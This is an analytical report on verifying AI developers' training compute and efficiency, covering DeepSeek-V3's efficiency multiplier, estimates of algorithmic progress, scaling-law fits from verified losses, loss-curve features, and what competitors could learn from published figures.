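In December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report with both compute and performance figures for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The report also lists the model's scores on common benchmarks next to those of its competitors.

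The disclosed figures are consistent. The 6ND rule with active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the run. Multiplying the GPU-hours by 30 to 50% of a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gives 3.0 to 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train. Andrej Karpathy pointed out that this was about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. The ratio in FLOP is 11.6. DeepSeek's own table shows the two models level on MMLU, at 88.5% and 88.6%, so the efficiency multiplier on that test is also about 11.6. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on MMLU-Pro, 75.9% to 73.3%. With the slope from Mertens and colleagues, that lead implies another factor of about 1.5, which raises the multiplier to roughly 17.

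DeepSeek-V3's efficiency lead looks much smaller against a more efficient competitor. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 2.4 times DeepSeek-V3's compute. It scores 71.6% on MMLU-Pro in DeepSeek's table, and adjusting for the gap between the two models' scores brings the multiplier to about 4.5. Meta chose a conservative dense design for Llama to keep training stable, so comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama reflects Meta's caution as well as DeepSeek's skill.

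Most of the public argument was about the $5.576 million. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. These objections weaken the claim that a competitor could build such a model from scratch for under $6 million. They have little effect on the multiplier, because Meta's GPU-hours also leave out Meta's experiments.

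Distillation would affect the multiplier more directly. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If DeepSeek did this on a large scale, some of the efficiency came from compute that OpenAI had paid for. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute in such cases, so they record the saving as an efficiency gain.

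Whether DeepSeek-V3 was a breakthrough also depends on how fast everyone else was improving. Epoch AI's database puts the original GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on second-hand reports. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 on most tests 21 months later with 6.4 times less compute, close to the 6.8-fold reduction expected if efficiency triples each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2025 that the model was a point on an existing trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his guess that the trend was about fourfold a year. DeepSeek also came close to OpenAI's o1 within months on less compute. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI piece, finds this less of a mystery if training efficiency improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek used a lot of distillation.

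The regression by Mertens and colleagues also fits this reading. Its factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek covers all the company's models in the sample and is much smaller than Microsoft's.

### How fast the baseline moves

A multiplier against a 2022 baseline includes the whole field's progress since then. If the field improved threefold a year, a typical developer would be 81 times as efficient after four years, and a 2026 model with a multiplier of 42 against Hoffmann's law would be less efficient than a typical competitor. Estimating a developer's lead over current rivals from its multiplier therefore requires a rate of algorithmic progress, and published rates differ widely.

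The best-known figure comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 6.4 a year. Ho later recalculated the upper end with updated data and got 64. An earlier estimate for image recognition was similar, with compute halving every nine months.

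In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave a central estimate of about 6. The paper assumes that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b captures the quality of the methods and data. Its procedure has two steps:

1. Estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe, so that only compute varies. The paper had three usable families, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each, and an average k of 0.168.
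2. Use that k to calculate b for every model with known compute, and measure how fast b rises among the leading models. The answer was 0.297 a year.

The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year. The weak point of this estimate is k. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much. When they estimated k from all models together, the factor fell to 2.7 or 3.5, depending on which models they treated as leading. They expected this approach to underestimate the rate, because better methods and larger runs arrived at the same time, and fitting one slope to all the models attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

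The highest widely discussed estimate is for "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach a capability falls after a model first reaches it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that used the least compute yet to reach that level. The median slope is a gain of 16× per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement of the levels is about 60×.

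Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. The reduction in compute alone implies that algorithmic efficiency improved at a rate of about 40-fold a year.

Critics raised several objections to the estimate:

- The slopes vary enormously between capability levels. The steepest comes to a gain of about 30,000 a year and the shallowest to about 2.
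- Some lines start from inefficient models. Grok 3 was the earliest model in the data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Nobody had improved training methods tenfold in a week.
- Newer models have had more chance to train for the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which the training total leaves out.

The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the two models that a critic thought were driving the result. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. The author's overall guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The author predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek score would fall by a factor of 20 within a year, and the critic predicted about 13.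 They disagreed more about whether such a fall should count as algorithmic progress.

Several newer figures are lower. The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives a shared 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. Ho's best guess, based on all the evidence and including post-training, is 10 times a year.

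| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4; up to 64 with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models, k from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Leading models, k from all models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16–60 | 2–30,000 between capability levels |
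| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 | Not given |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training, with post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 | Not given |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The 2024 figure leaves out post-training, which contributed little before late 2024 and a great deal afterwards. Catch-up rates include gains from distillation and synthetic data from stronger models. Followers use both, so these rates are suitable for estimating how soon a follower can match a leader, but they are misleading as estimates of how quickly leaders improve, because leaders have no stronger model to learn from.

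The 2024 study also assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimate, argued that this could bias the rate in either direction, and Ho accepts that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study found. Mertens and colleagues instead give each large developer its own level of efficiency and still find a rate near 3.

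Better data probably explains a large part of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho doubts that changes in architecture could account for that. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they care about, and Gundlach's low figure for fixed data is what we would expect if this shift caused much of the gain.

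The gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments with the main innovations of the period accounted for less than a factor of 10, and other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000-fold, although the largest experiments stopped at 10¹⁸.

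By this account, most of the measured progress came from two changes that help more as runs grow, the transformer and the move from Kaplan's split of parameters and tokens to Hoffmann's. For an inspector, this means a lead measured on a small run may be much larger or smaller at frontier scale. An inspector can't safely rank two developers whose runs differ a hundredfold in compute using a single multiplier for each, even if both multipliers are accurate. The extrapolation over five orders of magnitude is questionable, though, and it provides little information about gains from data.

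### The size of a gain and its source

The multiplier measures the combined effect of everything that makes a developer more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of output growth that capital and labour growth don't explain. A multiplier of 3 could come from a better architecture, cleaner data, training on a stronger model's outputs, more careful tuning or a mixture of these, and the verified pair of numbers would be the same in each case.

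Magnusson and colleagues describe a table of word counts that gives a multiplier of 1.57 at a billion parameters. The table adds no learned parameters, but it takes up to 797 gigabytes of ordinary computer memory, which a FLOP count ignores. An outsider who saw only the multiplier would have no reason to suspect such a table. Distillation can produce a far larger multiplier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's capability with about 3% of the compute, which is a multiplier of over 30 for a developer that may have found no new training method.

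Verified values can still narrow down where in training a gain arose. If a developer has a high multiplier on pretraining loss, its advantage probably lies in its architecture, data or training method. If the multiplier is ordinary on loss but high on benchmark scores, post-training or material aimed at the tests is a more likely cause. The published figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 fit the second pattern, with nearly equal losses but very different capabilities. If an inspector also releases active and total parameter counts, these show whether the model is sparse, which is one of the better-known ways to save compute.

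METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and deliberately separated the question of how much the company's progress had sped up from the question of why. It published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason and attributed most of the change to AI assistance with research.

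Readers of METR's report therefore know roughly how much faster Anthropic is improving the results it gets from its compute, but not which changes to training produced the gain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had redacted exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions also limited how detailed its published estimates of the acceleration could be, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

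## What a series of values from one developer reveals

An outsider who has only one loss value from a developer must borrow a scaling law from another team, and the choice of law can change the compute estimate by a factor of five or more. With three or more losses and the compute used to reach each, the outsider can fit a law to the developer's own runs instead. The fitted law includes the effects of the developer's data, tokenizer, architecture and training recipe, even if the outsider knows nothing about them.

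### Fitting a private scaling law

Suppose an inspector has confirmed the compute and final pretraining loss of three runs, all measured on the same text. They used 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and their losses were 2.139, 2.005 and 1.911. If each run split its compute between parameters and tokens about as well as possible, the loss depends only on compute:

L(C) = E + K/Cᵍ

E is the irreducible loss, K sets the scale and the exponent g sets how fast the loss falls. Because each run used ten times the compute of the one before, an outsider can find E and g by hand:

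1. Subtract neighbouring losses. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.134 and the second by 0.094.
2. Divide the second drop by the first, which gives 0.70. E cancelled out in the subtraction, so this ratio equals 10⁻ᵍ, and g is 0.154.
3. Add up all the drops still to come, each 0.70 times the one before. They total 0.221, so E is 1.911 − 0.221 = 1.690.
4. The next drop is 0.094 × 0.70 = 0.066, which predicts a loss of 1.845 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

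The three losses in this example were calculated from Hoffmann's published constants, assuming each run used the least compute that reaches its loss. The correct values are therefore known to be 1.69 for E, 0.154 for g and 1.845 for the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP. The outsider recovers all three without having seen Hoffmann's law. If the developer later released a loss of 1.80 without a compute figure, the outsider could use the curve to estimate that the run took about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

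Small errors in the losses matter a lot, though. The next table changes only the loss of the middle run.

| Loss at 10²³ FLOP | Exponent g | Irreducible loss E | Predicted loss at 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute implied by a loss of 1.80 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.995 | 0.234 | 1.793 | 1.862 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.004 | 0.162 | 1.705 | 1.847 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.005 | 0.154 | 1.690 | 1.845 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.006 | 0.146 | 1.674 | 1.843 | 7 × 10²⁵ |
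| 2.015 | 0.076 | 1.370 | 1.824 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

An error of 0.001 shifts E by about 0.016, but it shifts the predicted loss at 10²⁵ FLOP by only 0.002. The compute implied by a loss of 1.80 changes by 20 to 30%, a much smaller error than a borrowed law would give. With an error of 0.01, the same loss could imply anything from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

E is unstable because a lower E with a smaller exponent produces almost the same curve over the measured range. *Predict before you train* (2026), which fits Hoffmann's formula to models of particle collisions, had this problem even with a whole grid of runs. A change in the scale of its size term could be almost offset by a change in the exponent. The data also could not distinguish E from zero, although the true value must be positive.

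Some noise in the loss values is unavoidable. In the published sets of runs that *Ambiguous Fits* examined, each loss came from one training run with one random seed. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits the same three-constant formula using five seeds to estimate the expected loss, but an inspector is unlikely to get five copies of an expensive run.

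A formula with three constants can also fit three losses exactly, so the outsider can't tell whether the formula is wrong without a fourth run. With more runs, the outsider could also calculate the range of estimates from fits that match the data almost equally well. For a three-constant formula, the algorithm in *Ambiguous Fits* took less than a minute to find each end of that range.

### Runs that don't belong to one family

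The calculation assumes the developer used the same recipe for all three runs. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the models used to fit a scaling law typically share an architecture and training distribution and differ only in size and token count.

If the developer doubled its efficiency before the third run, the loss at 10²⁴ FLOP would be 1.889 instead of 1.911. The same four steps would then give an irreducible loss of 1.14 and predict 1.789 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the improved recipe would actually reach 1.830. The prediction would be too low because the outsider would have mistaken a one-time improvement for a better return on compute.

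A company's successive products suit this method poorly because the recipe usually changes between them. The small test runs that a developer makes before a large one are much better. An inspector who verified those would release the same data that the developer uses to plan the large run. Marin publishes such runs, and the name of one, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, includes its compute, parameters and tokens. Anyone can use runs like this to check how many a good fit needs.

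### The loss figure in the GPT-4 report

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI published a private scaling law of this kind but left out GPT-4's absolute training compute. The report's first figure plots the final loss of GPT-4 and several smaller models against training compute, scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1. OpenAI measured the loss on a dataset drawn from its internal code, which was not in the training set and which outsiders don't have.

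A dotted line shows the fitted curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. OpenAI fitted it only to smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results, and reports that the prediction was accurate.

To see what the scaling hides, write C₄ for GPT-4's training compute and u for a model's compute as a fraction of it. Then C = u × C₄, and the curve becomes

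L = (a × C₄ᵇ) × uᵇ + c

A reader who measures the dots can recover b and c, which don't depend on C₄, and the term in brackets, which is GPT-4's reducible loss. But a and C₄ only appear multiplied together, so every value of C₄ fits the figure equally well. In the worked example, replacing the three compute totals with 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would give the same exponent, the same irreducible loss and the same predicted loss of 1.845 for a run ten times larger. A reader couldn't tell whether the largest run took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

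The figure shows the relative return to compute. With the example's exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. A competitor could compare this roughly with its own curve, but the exponent may be different for other text. Outsiders can make little use of the absolute losses because they can't measure another model on the same code.

A second figure plots results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, against the same compute axis. OpenAI fitted a similar power law to the logarithm of the pass rate, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The figure covers one of six difficulty groups, and OpenAI says its predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Because both figures use the same axis, a reader can match a loss to a pass rate at each scale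 without knowing the compute.

OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

### Loss during a single run

Some verification schemes would also produce values during training, such as the regular capability tests that Petrie and colleagues suggest. Losses at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) look like a cheap substitute for several runs, but they contain less information, because the number of parameters never changes within a run. Hoffmann's formula becomes

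L = (E + A/Nᵃ) + B/Dᵇ

where the part in brackets is constant. An outsider who fits a curve to the losses can estimate that constant but can't tell how much of it is E. For Chinchilla, the printed constants make it 1.77, and someone who took that for the irreducible loss would be 0.08 too high. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses 200 to 800 checkpoints for each of its fits, but takes them from models of different sizes. In the rare cases where all the checkpoints had the same size or token count, its researchers could not fit the law and used the lowest loss reached as the irreducible loss.

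Checkpoints are better for predicting where the same run will end. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a curve to the validation losses from the first part of a run and compares the predicted endpoint with the actual one.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, provides unusually complete evidence because the developers released the training logs of all six models. They trained four of these, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens. When they divided each model's loss by its final value and plotted it against progress through the run, the four curves nearly coincided. Dividing by the final value makes the curves meet at the end, but it doesn't force the earlier parts to match. So when a developer adjusts its training settings consistently as models get larger, one can infer almost nothing about a model's size from the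 shape of its loss curve.

### Changes of data

Loss curves often show when a developer changed its training data. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) compares two versions of a small Hindi model called LilMoo, trained on about 376 and 356 billion tokens. The first version used one data mixture throughout, and its loss fell smoothly. The second used several, and its loss jumped at each change. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), each segment of the published loss curve corresponds to one training stage.

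A loss curve can even reveal how a developer stored its data. Mellum 2's developers had sorted their text so that duplicate passages fell at the same place in each of 16 equal portions. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that this caused 16 small dips in the loss in each training phase. An outsider who noticed the dips could count the portions and guess that the data contained duplicates.

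These jumps make the loss a bad measure of progress. The largest K2-Horizon model (23 billion active parameters) had an average loss of 0.88 at the end of its first phase of pretraining. The developers then changed the data mixture and reset the optimizer (the part of the program that adjusts the weights), and the loss rose to 1.10. After another 8 trillion tokens it was still 0.98, so someone who saw only the first and last values would think the model had got worse.

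The error can also go the other way. Four further stages, with more carefully chosen data and longer texts, added only about 13% to the same model's token count, and its loss ended at 0.41. By Hoffmann's printed constants, 13% more tokens would reduce the data term by about 3%. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small model for European languages whose loss fell sharply in the last tenth of pretraining, when the developers increased the share of high-quality text. They were also lowering the learning rate, so an outsider could not tell from the curve alone which change was responsible.

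All of these are training losses, measured on whatever text the model is learning from at the time. If the verified loss were measured on a fixed test text, a change of data would probably appear as a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Testing on two fixed texts could reveal more. According to *LLMs on the Line*, the training data determines how a model's losses on different texts relate to each other, so a change in that relationship would suggest that the developer had changed the data.

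### Restarts

When training becomes unstable and the loss spikes, developers often go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again from there. Near step 199,555 of its first phase, the largest K2-Horizon model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers first went back a short way, but the spike kept returning until they went back to step 196,000. More spikes followed soon after, and they resumed from one later checkpoint over forty times before going back further.

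The developer restarted from a checkpoint older than the latest one 40 times, and the longest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps. At about 34 million tokens per step, that is 141 billion tokens, or roughly 1% of the run. The final curve doesn't show discarded training. For example, *K2-V2* (2025), the report on the previous generation, leaves it out of its published curve. A count of the chips' operations would include it, so an inspector with both that count and the final curve could estimate how much training the developer discarded. The estimate would be rough, since 6ND is off by a few percent.

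The timing of spikes may also hint at the learning-rate schedule. In K2-V2, where the developers lowered the learning rate throughout training, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. In the K2-Horizon runs with a constant rate, only 43 to 67% did. The developers suspect that the constant rate explains the difference, but they haven't tested this.

Outsiders don't always agree on what a loss spike means. When Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model in public, the loss spiked much more often than it had for an earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Some observers told the team that the run was doomed, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable.

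### Repeated evaluations

Benchmark scores at successive checkpoints can rise quickly with little extra compute. Between the first and last of its four later stages, the largest K2-Horizon model's GPQA Diamond score rose from 70.7% to 84.9%, while its token count grew by about 5%. On Denain's trend, a 14-point gain corresponds to about 15 times the compute. Its MMLU score rose by 0.4 points over the same period. If an inspector released both series of scores, outsiders would have a strong hint that the developer had added data for scientific reasoning, and not much more compute.

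A single score can be badly wrong. At one checkpoint, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint, and the loss showed no spike. A device meant to halt training when a score exceeded a limit would let the run continue if it tested the model during such a dip.

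## What a competitor gains beyond what is already public

Some of what a rival could learn from verified numbers is available without any inspection. Shavit and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues both judged that their schemes give little away. The wider case that such numbers are harmless rests on three claims:

1. Developers already publish benchmark scores.
2. Outsiders already estimate a model's size from its price and speed, and a company's compute from its chips and power supply.
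3. An estimate isn't a method. A rival who learns that a developer trained a good model cheaply still doesn't know how.

### What developers publish

Developers already publish detailed benchmark scores. When it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 62.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It also said the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on OSWorld with 85% fewer output tokens. Anyone can use such results to measure how far one group of developers trails another. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index.

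But the developer decides which tests to report, and when. Scores also reveal little about training compute, as the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 showed. Developers publish losses less often, and OpenAI measured the ones it has released on its own code, which nobody else can test a model on. Few developers of closed models publish compute totals, parameter counts or token counts. The claim is therefore true of scores but not of most other values an inspector might release.

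### Size from price, speed and responses

A larger model needs more chip time for each token it writes, so it is slower to use, more expensive to serve, or both. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used this to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

1. He took the original GPT-4 as a reference, at 1.8 trillion parameters.
2. He compared prices and speeds. GPT-4o cost $10 per million output tokens and wrote 100 to 150 tokens a second for each user. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and wrote at most about 55, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.
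3. He modelled how fast and how cheaply GPT-4 and smaller versions of it would run on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour.
4. Allowing for a profit margin, he judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters.

Erdil warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two, because it depends heavily on a guessed profit margin. Anthropic sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $15 per million output tokens and about 60 tokens a second, which might have covered the cost of serving even the original GPT-4 on a very efficient setup. Erdil's estimate of about 400 billion parameters for Sonnet rests partly on the assumption that Anthropic charged well above cost. OpenAI has also never confirmed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. If it had 1.2 trillion, an eighth of that would be 150 billion. Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion for GPT-4o is compatible with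 both figures, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's dimensions from the limited data that a commercial interface returns and its response time. On 32 open models, the estimates of the hidden dimension (the model's internal width) were off by 23% on average. Estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters, provided that the width was accurate. Closed frontier models are much larger than most open ones, and nobody can measure the error on them.

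The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost about $2 million at GPT-4o's output price. A large competitor could easily afford that. Most providers have restricted what their interfaces return, and Ellis and colleagues suggest this may have been a response to earlier attacks of this kind. If so, they considered these facts worth protecting.

Factual-recall tests give another estimate of model size, usually within a factor of three on open models. A rival who already knows a released model's size to within a factor of two or three would gain little from the exact parameter count, so this part of the harmlessness argument is mostly right for released models.

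### Compute from chips and power

Training compute is harder to estimate from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate the capacity of a data centre:

1. They find the site through news, permits and satellite images, and count the cooling units and the fans on them.
2. They convert the equipment's type and size into cooling capacity, then divide by an overhead factor to get the power that the computers draw.
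3. They infer the type of chip from the owner's known purchases and divide the power by what one chip and its share of the server need.
4. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed.

By Epoch AI's own analysis, 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistakes about the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and first estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%.

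The capacity of a site is weak evidence of how much compute any one training run used. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts for a Google data centre in Nebraska, enough for the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, and labels the likely user, Google DeepMind, "speculative". A run that used the whole site for 100 days at 30 to 50% of peak speed would take 1.0 to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. A run on a quarter of the site for 30 days would take only 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁶, and a satellite image can't distinguish the two.

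Estimates of a whole company's compute also don't show how much went into a particular model. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its *Leading AI companies* lists a tool from September 2026 with data on the compute use of five leading developers.

Rivals may have better estimates than the public does. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own data-centre model to companies for purposes such as business intelligence. But even an excellent model of buildings and chips would leave rivals guessing how long a run lasted and what share of the site it used. A verified compute total for a named run would settle both questions.

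### Estimates and methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists 44 ways an adversary could obtain "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The list draws on existing literature and 20 experts, and includes stolen passwords, bribery, hidden microphones and careless conversation at conferences. It doesn't include inference from published results. The nearest entry is "model extraction", in which an attacker sends a model many queries and deduces its properties from the answers.

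The omission is only weak evidence that published numbers are safe. RAND's researchers call the list incomplete, and it covers only unauthorised acquisition, which excludes a competitor reading an inspector's published figure. Elsewhere, they note that outsiders might partly infer a new model's architecture from published benchmark results, or from its outputs and response times.

Epoch AI made an inference of the second kind in September 2026. It measured how long four models take to start answering as the prompt gets longer. For two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the delay grew faster than the prompt, as it would if every token were compared with every other. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew almost in proportion to the prompt's length. Epoch AI concluded that the two companies had made very different architectural choices for long prompts. A competitor would know that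 Anthropic had probably found a way to process them with less computation, but would still have to work out the method.

Some sets of numbers count as insights under RAND's definition, which includes discoveries about scaling laws and about how to divide compute between parameters and data (Brass-Gershovich et al.). If an inspector released the loss and compute of several runs from one developer, a rival could fit the developer's private scaling law. A verified parameter count and token count for a large run would show how the developer splits its compute. So the claim that an estimate isn't a method is much safer for a single value than for a series.

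RAND's report also has a fictional example that resembles the release of a verified number. A company has a training recipe, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that reaches a given capability with much less compute than its competitors need. A researcher on another team asks how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. At the second of RAND's five security levels, she receives a summary instead of the recipe. At the third, the company logs and monitors the transfer. At the fourth, two people must approve it, and the summary carries a unique marker so the company can trace a leak.

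RAND treats a description of the recipe's efficiency as far less sensitive than the recipe, but still restricts it inside the company. A verified compute multiplier is vaguer than that description and presumably needs less protection, but RAND's controls wouldn't cover it if an inspector published it. The publication review at the fourth level covers only the company's own papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work.

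Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. It let METR publish how much faster its models were improving but redacted the cause, so it evidently considered the cause more sensitive.

### What verification adds

Verification spares a competitor from having to judge whether a developer's announcement is true. A company might exaggerate its efficiency to attract investors, or understate its compute to stay below a legal threshold. Outsiders could check that DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours were consistent with its other figures, but not that they were true. If the total had been verified, the only remaining dispute would have been about what it covered. A compute estimate based on a verified loss can still be wrong by a factor of five, because verification doesn't improve the scaling law used to make the estimate.

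Precision helps a competitor most when a value needs no further inference. The exact compute total from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' counter would replace the thirteenfold range in the Omaha example. Precision helps less with a loss or benchmark score, because converting it to compute usually introduces far more error than measuring it.

Verified values can also describe models that no customer can use. Competitors need access to a product to observe its price, speed and factual recall, whereas an inspector could release a loss or benchmark value during training. Developers keep some strong models to themselves. In late 2026, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 covered Anthropic's loss curve under a headline saying it had exposed three generations of very powerful internal models. Anthropic chose to publish that curve, but under an inspection regime that released such values, the timing would depend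 on the regime's rules.

Inspection could also cover runs that a developer would never mention, because compute accounting requires a record of every large run, including those that failed. If the record showed a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that led to no product, a competitor might suspect that some approach had failed at that scale and be more cautious about trying something similar. But the run could also have ended for an unrelated reason, such as a hardware fault or a change of plan.

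### What a rival could do with an estimate

A competitor can already measure how far it trails the best released models, but not unreleased ones. Suppose it is 8 points behind the best released model on Epoch AI's index, which is about four months at the recent rate of progress. If an inspector then published a score for an unreleased model 8 points above the best released one, the competitor would learn that it was about eight months behind. It might invest more, or drop plans for a product that would be out of date at launch.

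A competitor could use a verified compute total to copy the scale of a developer's investment. Suppose an inspector confirmed that a run took 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, that is 100 days of work for about 146,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly three quarters of the Omaha site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the whole site at $9.0 billion, so comparable equipment would cost about $6.6 billion. A competitor could do this calculation for any compute total it guessed, but with a verified total and the model's score, it would also know what performance that investment had achieved.

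**A competitor learns that a gain is possible.** If a developer reached the same loss as its rival with a third of the compute, the rival would know that a threefold saving exists. A company that spends $300 million on a training run would save $200 million each time, which could justify a large research effort to find the method. ChinaTalk counts such proven gains among the things that help Chinese developers keep up, but it doesn't separate their effect from the others, so it's unclear how much it helps just to know that a gain is possible.

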